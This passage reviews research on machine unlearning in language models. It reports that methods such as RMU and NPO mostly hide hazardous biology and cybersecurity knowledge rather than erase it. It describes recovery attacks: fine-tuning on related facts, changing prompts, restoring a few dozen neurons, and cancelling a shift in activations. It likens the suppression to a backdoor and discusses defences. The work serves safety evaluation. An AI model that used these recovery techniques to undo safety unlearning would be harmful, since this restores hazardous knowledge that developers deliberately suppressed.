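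Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They counted only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. Retraining can also improve a model that has unlearned nothing, so they retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

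For facts the model had learned in pretraining, including those tested by WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which keeps about 80% of the original advantage over guessing. Even with guessing discounted, the methods had suppressed most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

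On the dates, retraining restored much of the forgotten knowledge even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. Weak unlearning therefore doesn't explain the recovery.

One check of whether the facts were independent used invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored 31.2% on one group after training on the others, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody can run this check on real facts that the model already knows, so some of those may depend on each other slightly more.

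The birthday results also differed for old and new knowledge. When a model learned the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining brought back little after two of the three methods, though the recovery rate for RMU was still high. Experiments on TOFU, which also adds its facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for a real domain, but the birthdays are only one dataset.

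The test is difficult to apply to a skill such as programming, because independent facts are hard to find. Retraining might also fail to reveal facts that a method has hidden separately, in different parts of the model. To explore this second problem, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

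### Methods built to resist relearning

Sondej and colleagues argue that unlearning is easy to undo because most methods change the wrong parts of the model's representations. The strongest patterns in biology text also appear in harmless text, such as those for "virus" or even "the". Ordinary unlearning makes much of its change to these shared patterns, and fine-tuning on similar text reverses it. Their method, RepSelect (Representation Selectivity), limits updates to the shared patterns and concentrates on those specific to the forget set.

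It adds up the weight updates for all the forget texts and finds the k directions that contribute most, with k normally set to 512. It then weakens each activation vector a along those directions:

$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

Here v<sub>i</sub> is a direction, λ<sub>i</sub> is its strength and λ<sub>min</sub> is the strength of the weakest of the k directions. The strongest directions almost disappear, while the weakest is unchanged. RepSelect treats the gradients the same way and then changes the weights in a single step.

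The forget data in the main biology test could hardly have matched the exam better. For each of 189 WMDP questions with short answers, GPT-4.1 wrote sentences stating the fact that the question tests, and Sondej and colleagues used three per question, 567 in all. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on the sentences for half of the questions and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger had done. They measured the average probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, with the highest value during any fine-tuning:

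| Test | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the other facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Across three models and five datasets, the reduction that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods. An attack designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works recovered less of the removed knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%.

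Most of the gap between RepSelect and NPO existed before the attack. For every method, unlearning stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO barely lowered the answer probability. The comparison therefore mainly shows that RepSelect removes more knowledge for the same damage. Raising the limit thirtyfold still left every other method above 11%, though these runs reused settings tuned for the stricter limit.

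Two other results make it harder to say how complete the removal was. Without unlearning, the models' written answers after the fine-tuning attack contained 28.3% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 25.2% with NPO and 16.9% with RepSelect. A model that never knew the facts would also match some words by chance, but the paper doesn't measure how many. In a test with five sample questions and answers in the prompt, the score fell from 0.517 without unlearning to 0.001 with RepSelect. The paper describes this measure inconsistently. If it is accuracy on the usual four options, a model that doesn't know the answers should score about 0.25, and a score near zero would suggest that the model had stopped answering the questions normally.

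The fine-tuning attack also used only 282 short sentences, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Sondej and colleagues chose settings at which recovery levelled off within ten passes, so more passes over the same sentences would probably not have recovered more knowledge, though more varied material might have.

Other methods try to make fine-tuning itself less effective. Sharpness-aware minimisation accounts for a step of relearning each time it updates the weights. In Sondej and colleagues' test, adding it to NPO left an answer probability of 15.6%, slightly worse than NPO alone, although they reused the settings they had tuned for NPO. BECON, the method from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, flattens the loss around the released weights. A small step of length ρ lowers the loss L on the unwanted material by at most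 about ρ‖∇L‖, so shrinking the gradient limits what an attacker gains from the step. The paper reports that models treated this way resist relearning better after unlearning.

A model that relearns slowly may still have the knowledge, and an attacker who finds better training settings could recover it. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier defence against harmful fine-tuning. After they tried many settings, the protected model reached the same accuracy as the original model given the same kind of fine-tuning.

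### Recovery after keyword-matched or machine-written forget sets

No published study appears to have tested whether fine-tuning brings knowledge back to a model that unlearned a plain keyword-matched set or text written from only a domain name. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the BiForget study ran this test.

Deeb and Roger also used forget text written by language models, as did Sondej and colleagues, but in both cases the models wrote it from the facts in the test, so it had none of the gaps that a keyword list leaves. Deeb and Roger did try forget text that was related to the test facts but did not necessarily state them. RMU worked better with this text than gradient ascent did. They take this as a sign that RMU generalises more, but draw no conclusion about whether the effect lasts.

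Using whole documents as forget text may do more damage to the model than using short sentences. Sondej and colleagues used sentences that state little besides the hazardous fact, and found that longer paraphrases with harmless context did more damage. Most of a keyword-matched document is harmless context. A method that must stay within a fixed limit on damage might then remove less of the target knowledge.

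The closest case to a forget set built from keywords is the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues released after unlearning with RMU, because its cybersecurity forget set began as a keyword search. Pan and Wang's conversations recovered almost no cybersecurity knowledge from this model. It scored 31.1% at first, 31.4% when asked to reconsider, and 33.1% with a wrong answer ruled out, which is almost exactly what guessing would give. When Deeb and Roger retrained the same model on some of the WMDP facts, it regained most of its lost accuracy on the others. Their questions came from WMDP as a whole, so the result isn't specific to cybersecurity. Still, the conversations alone would have given a developer little reason to suspect that so much knowledge remained in the weights.

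## Studies of what changes inside the unlearned model

If a little fine-tuning can bring answers back, unlearning must have blocked them somehow. Several studies compare models before and after unlearning to find out how. This matters when building a forget set, because blocking a whole domain and erasing particular facts probably require different documents.

### Ranking the answers instead of choosing a letter

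In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity domain. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on 23 models whose accuracy on the usual exam of 1,987 questions had dropped towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up. But in 14 of them, the text of the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

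The two scores come from different measurements. For a question q with answer options a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>4</sub>, they are in outline

$$\text{letter}=\arg\max_{L\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p_\theta(L\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_4),\qquad \text{text}=\arg\max_{i}\;p_\theta(a_i\mid q)$$

To produce the right letter, the model has to process all four options, choose one and match it to its letter, and unlearning can break any of these steps. The ranking uses only the probability of each answer's own words. For example, a model that responds "A" to everything after unlearning will score about 25% on the exam, but when asked which mite infests bee colonies, it may still assign "varroa" a much higher probability than the names of three other mites.

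Ranking has its own bias toward common phrases, which tend to be more probable than rare ones whatever the question. Even so, models that lack the knowledge seem to score low. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar measure in biology, and their filtered models scored about 25%. A model without the knowledge would probably do somewhat better here, because the questions the original model got right must include some that are easy to guess. Still, guessing alone is unlikely to explain getting more than half of them right.

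However, as Infobae points out, the count doesn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. Recognising the right answer among four is much easier than explaining a procedure.

### Noise that appears on domain text

Shone and Dunlap looked for the cause in the model's neurons, the small units inside each layer. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to:

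$$r \;\leftarrow\; r + a(x)\,w$$

Here r is the residual stream, and a(x) is how strongly the neuron fires on text x. Multiplying a(x) by 50 adds 50 times as much of the same vector, which can be much larger than everything else in the total.

According to Infobae, in the models that looked best on the usual test, certain neurons fired roughly 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning but stayed weak on other text. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor. Cybersecurity text activates the neurons, and the noise they add disrupts the computation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place.

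*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note based on a few days' work, had already given a similar account of RMU. It concluded that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous text, and that removing the junk mostly restores coherent writing. Restored coherence is weaker evidence than the ranking result, because a model can write coherently and still get the facts wrong. The note's finding is also what one would expect from RMU's loss.

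The Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026) reports that two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, both shift the model's internal signals in one common direction when a question is about cybersecurity. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

This suggests that 14 may be an undercount. The K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would probably fall outside the 14, yet most of their answers were recoverable. Failing the ranking test therefore doesn't prove removal either, because strong enough noise can also disrupt the ranking.

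### Answers suppressed in the last layers

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (the method that Tamirisa and colleagues designed to resist fine-tuning) left a different pattern. In these models, the answer seems to take shape in the middle layers before later layers suppress it. Infobae reports that the damage affects cybersecurity text and other text alike. The figures in 新智元 suggest that this is because unlearning strengthened neurons that already fired on all kinds of text. Most of these neurons now fired 3 to 50 times as strongly, and with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times.

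This fits earlier experiments, in which gradient ascent often ruined the model's general ability. It may also explain why Pan and Wang recovered many answers from their NPO models by asking again, but almost none from RMU. A second request could weaken a block that acts only on the final output, but it would not remove noise that the subject triggers, because the subject is still in the conversation. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run both kinds of test on the same models.

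*Erase or Hide?* (2025) also concludes that widely used unlearning methods leave the target knowledge in the weights. It measured neurons' positive and negative influence on that knowledge separately. Removing the knowledge should shrink the positive influence, but the positive influence remained and the negative influence grew. The paper concludes from this that the methods bring in further neurons to suppress the knowledge.

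### Restoring a few neurons

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the altered neurons caused the failures. In some of the models, restoring a small group of them to their state before unlearning brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. 新智元 reports that in several models, the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000.

Because this puts original weights back into the model, it could also be putting the knowledge back. The results for random neurons don't fully rule this out, because unlearning may hardly have changed most of those neurons. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), provides better evidence. It found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons,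 as 新智元 reports.

If cybersecurity facts are spread out in the same way as the 18 facts, a few dozen neurons are about enough to store one fact. These neurons could hardly store a whole range of exam answers, so they were more likely part of what blocked those answers. But the 18 facts included ones such as who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and technical knowledge may be organised differently.

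### Knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain

As Infobae summarises it, Shone and Dunlap think that a method that truly erased dangerous information might do badly on today's tests. Their most important argument for forget-set design is that a trained model may be unable to forget all the cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set leaves out. Knowledge of one subject is connected with knowledge of others, so trying to remove one part can damage information that nobody wanted to remove. They suggest separating the dangerous knowledge during training instead, as SGTM and GRAM try to do.

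In the beekeeping example, suppose the forget set covers only hive construction, while the exam also covers queen rearing. Texts about hives contain very little information about where the model stores facts about queens, but they do show what beekeeping text looks like. Training on them can therefore spoil answers about queens most easily by making the model malfunction whenever the subject is beekeeping. Some facts about queens might also be removed, since the two sets of facts could share weights, but the exam can't be used to distinguish removal from malfunction.

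Hu and colleagues roughly estimate that the texts in the WMDP cybersecurity forget set contain few of the exam's answers. If so, a method that brings accuracy close to 25% must affect many facts that don't appear in the forget set.

This would also explain why RMU worked about as well with 30 biology papers as with 600, since a few dozen may well be enough to make biology text recognisable.

Someone building a forget set therefore has to choose between blocking knowledge and erasing it. A small, typical sample of the domain may be enough for blocking, even if the keyword list misses some subtopics. Erasing requires the forget set to cover every fact, so recall matters much more than one would guess from the exam score. RepSelect's strong results against fine-tuning came from forget text that stated each tested fact outright, and a keyword search cannot guarantee such text.

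Shone and Dunlap's argument is also a problem for the strict definition of unlearning, in which a method has to generalise from a sample of documents to a whole concept. If they are right, such generalisation mostly produces blocking. But their evidence comes from 23 existing models, so it shows what current methods do and doesn't prove that no method could erase related facts given only a sample.

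### Forget-set words as triggers

Text from the domain triggers Shone and Dunlap's backdoor. Dang, Hoang and colleagues consider a smaller trigger, a single forget-set token in a harmless question. They have in mind an ordinary customer who can't see the weights and happens to use the word with no intent to attack.

In a backdoor attack, poisoned training examples pair a trigger word with bad behaviour. Dang, Hoang and colleagues argue that a forget set does the same by accident. Each time "hive" appears in the forget set, RMU pushes the model's activations towards the scrambled target. The word becomes linked to the scrambling, which then also happens when a question is about Apache Hive.

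They turn this into a small piece of mathematics. Let z be the model's internal representation of a harmless question. They assume that a forget-set token changes it to z + ε, where ε is small random noise with variance η in every direction. The change Δ in the model's output representation then follows

$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;\eta\,J^{\top}J\big)$$

where J, the Jacobian, measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in z. The damage grows with η, the size of the disturbance, and with the model's sensitivity to it.

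Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), targets this sensitivity. During unlearning, it adds a little independent random noise to the representation of each retain-set text, while the retain loss still trains the model towards its original behaviour. The model learns to behave normally despite small disturbances, including those caused by a stray forget-set token. RNA requires little extra computation and doesn't depend on a particular unlearning method. Dang, Hoang and colleagues report that it makes unlearned models significantly more robust to stray forget-set tokens while preserving both forgetting and general performance.

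Forgetting survives RNA, which is a little surprising because RMU itself uses noise to make the model forget. The reason may be the size of the disturbance. One stray word disturbs the representation slightly, while a question full of domain terms could disturb it far more than the noise the model was trained to handle. For a keyword-matched forget set, RNA looks like a useful addition to a retain set that contains other senses of the listed words, especially when the builder can't think of all those senses. However, it only protects harmless questions and leaves the target knowledge in place. Dang, Hoang and colleagues describe current unlearning as hiding knowledge rather than erasing it.

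They also argue that RMU and NPO do much the same thing. If v is random noise with variance μ, and ℓ is the loss on a forget-set text, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(z+v)\big]\approx\ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_z\,\ell(z)\big)$$

The last term contains the trace of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, a measure of the loss's curvature. They assume this trace is positive, so adding noise raises the loss on forget-set text. NPO raises the same loss directly, so they conclude that it works like added noise.

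The formula shows that noise raises the loss, but not that a higher loss must come from noise, since suppressing an answer just before the output can also raise it. Dang, Hoang and colleagues support the claim with an experiment, but Shone and Dunlap's results for NPO and SimNPO suggest late suppression instead. If the mechanisms differ, a remedy that reduces sensitivity to noise should help RMU more than NPO.

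### Which words in the question the answer depends on

Another approach leaves the model closed and changes the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, delete one token x<sub>i</sub> at a time from a prompt x and record how much less probable the answer y becomes:

$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},\,y)$$

LP is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The tokens with the largest positive C are the "KeyTokens", which the answer depends on most. The paper describes them as the model's focus, meaning their influence on the output, not the attention mechanism.

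They compared KeyTokens before and after unlearning for six methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO, on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had unlearned BBC news articles, the Harry Potter novels or WMDP's biology text. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the KeyTokens stayed largely the same:

| Forgotten material | Six methods: still answered correctly | Six methods: no longer answered correctly | RMU: still answered correctly | RMU: no longer answered correctly |
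|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6 | 35.4 | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| Harry Potter | 49.6 | 28.2 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| WMDP biology | 24.3 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 20.0 |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords that support the right answer. They also find that changing the prompt alone could recover much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

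The recovery result is good evidence of suppression, but the explanation of its cause is less well supported. The KeyTokens after unlearning were computed for whatever answer the model then gave, and a wrong answer will naturally depend on different words. The shift in focus could therefore as easily be a result of the wrong answer as its cause.

The WMDP figures are weak support because even where the model still answered correctly, the KeyTokens stayed the same on only about a quarter of the questions. A model can therefore often answer WMDP questions correctly after its KeyTokens change, although some of those answers must be lucky guesses. Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute the small difference to the multiple-choice format, which makes the model rely less on words in the question.

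The KeyTokens also differ from the words a builder would put on a keyword list. In one example, about a pay rise for nurses in Scotland, they include "What", "rise", "Scotland" and the "n" from the start of "nurses". The results therefore don't show that unlearning breaks the link between specialist terms and answers, which is what matters for a keyword list.

Their simpler and more convincing explanation for the loss of general ability is that unlearning penalises common words along with the rest of the forget-set text. Selective forget losses try to solve this problem.

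### How a keyword-matched set could score well for the wrong reason

These results suggest a risk for keyword-matched forget sets. Every document in such a set contains a listed term, while most text in a general retain set like Wikitext doesn't, so the listed words are among the most reliable differences between the two sets. The model could easily satisfy both parts of the loss by reacting to those words. If it did, its accuracy on exam questions written by specialists, which use many of the same words, would drop towards 25%, while its MMLU score would hardly change. The list would then appear to work very well even if the model had forgotten nothing.

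An expert-curated set carries some of the same risk, since papers on one subject share a vocabulary however they were chosen. Models unlearned with WMDP's cybersecurity set are about the closest available evidence for keyword-built sets, and the neurons in Shone and Dunlap's best-scoring models responded only weakly to text from outside the domain. But that set was strictly rated after the keyword search, so a plain keyword list might produce neurons that are much less able to distinguish the domain from other text.

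A researcher should be able to check this directly by measuring the strengthened neurons on beekeeping passages that avoid every listed word and on software manuals full of "hive". A neuron that fires on the bee passages responds to the subject, and one that fires on the manuals responds to the word. The ranking of answer texts would then help show whether the facts are still in the model. Both checks require access to the weights but no fine-tuning.

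Neurons could also help choose the documents. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons mostly beat keyword search and a search for similar text, but trained classifiers usually did better. Unlike those classifiers, neurons need no labelled examples, which suits someone who has only a list of words. They could sort the results of a keyword search, or find passages that describe the domain without using the listed words.

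All these studies compare unlearning methods or models, so they don't show whether keyword-matched, expert-curated and machine-written forget sets change the same neurons when the method stays fixed. Two sets could lead to the same exam score but change the inside of the model quite differently. For instance, with an over-broad biology keyword list, the neurons that unlearning strengthens would probably also fire on ordinary medical text.
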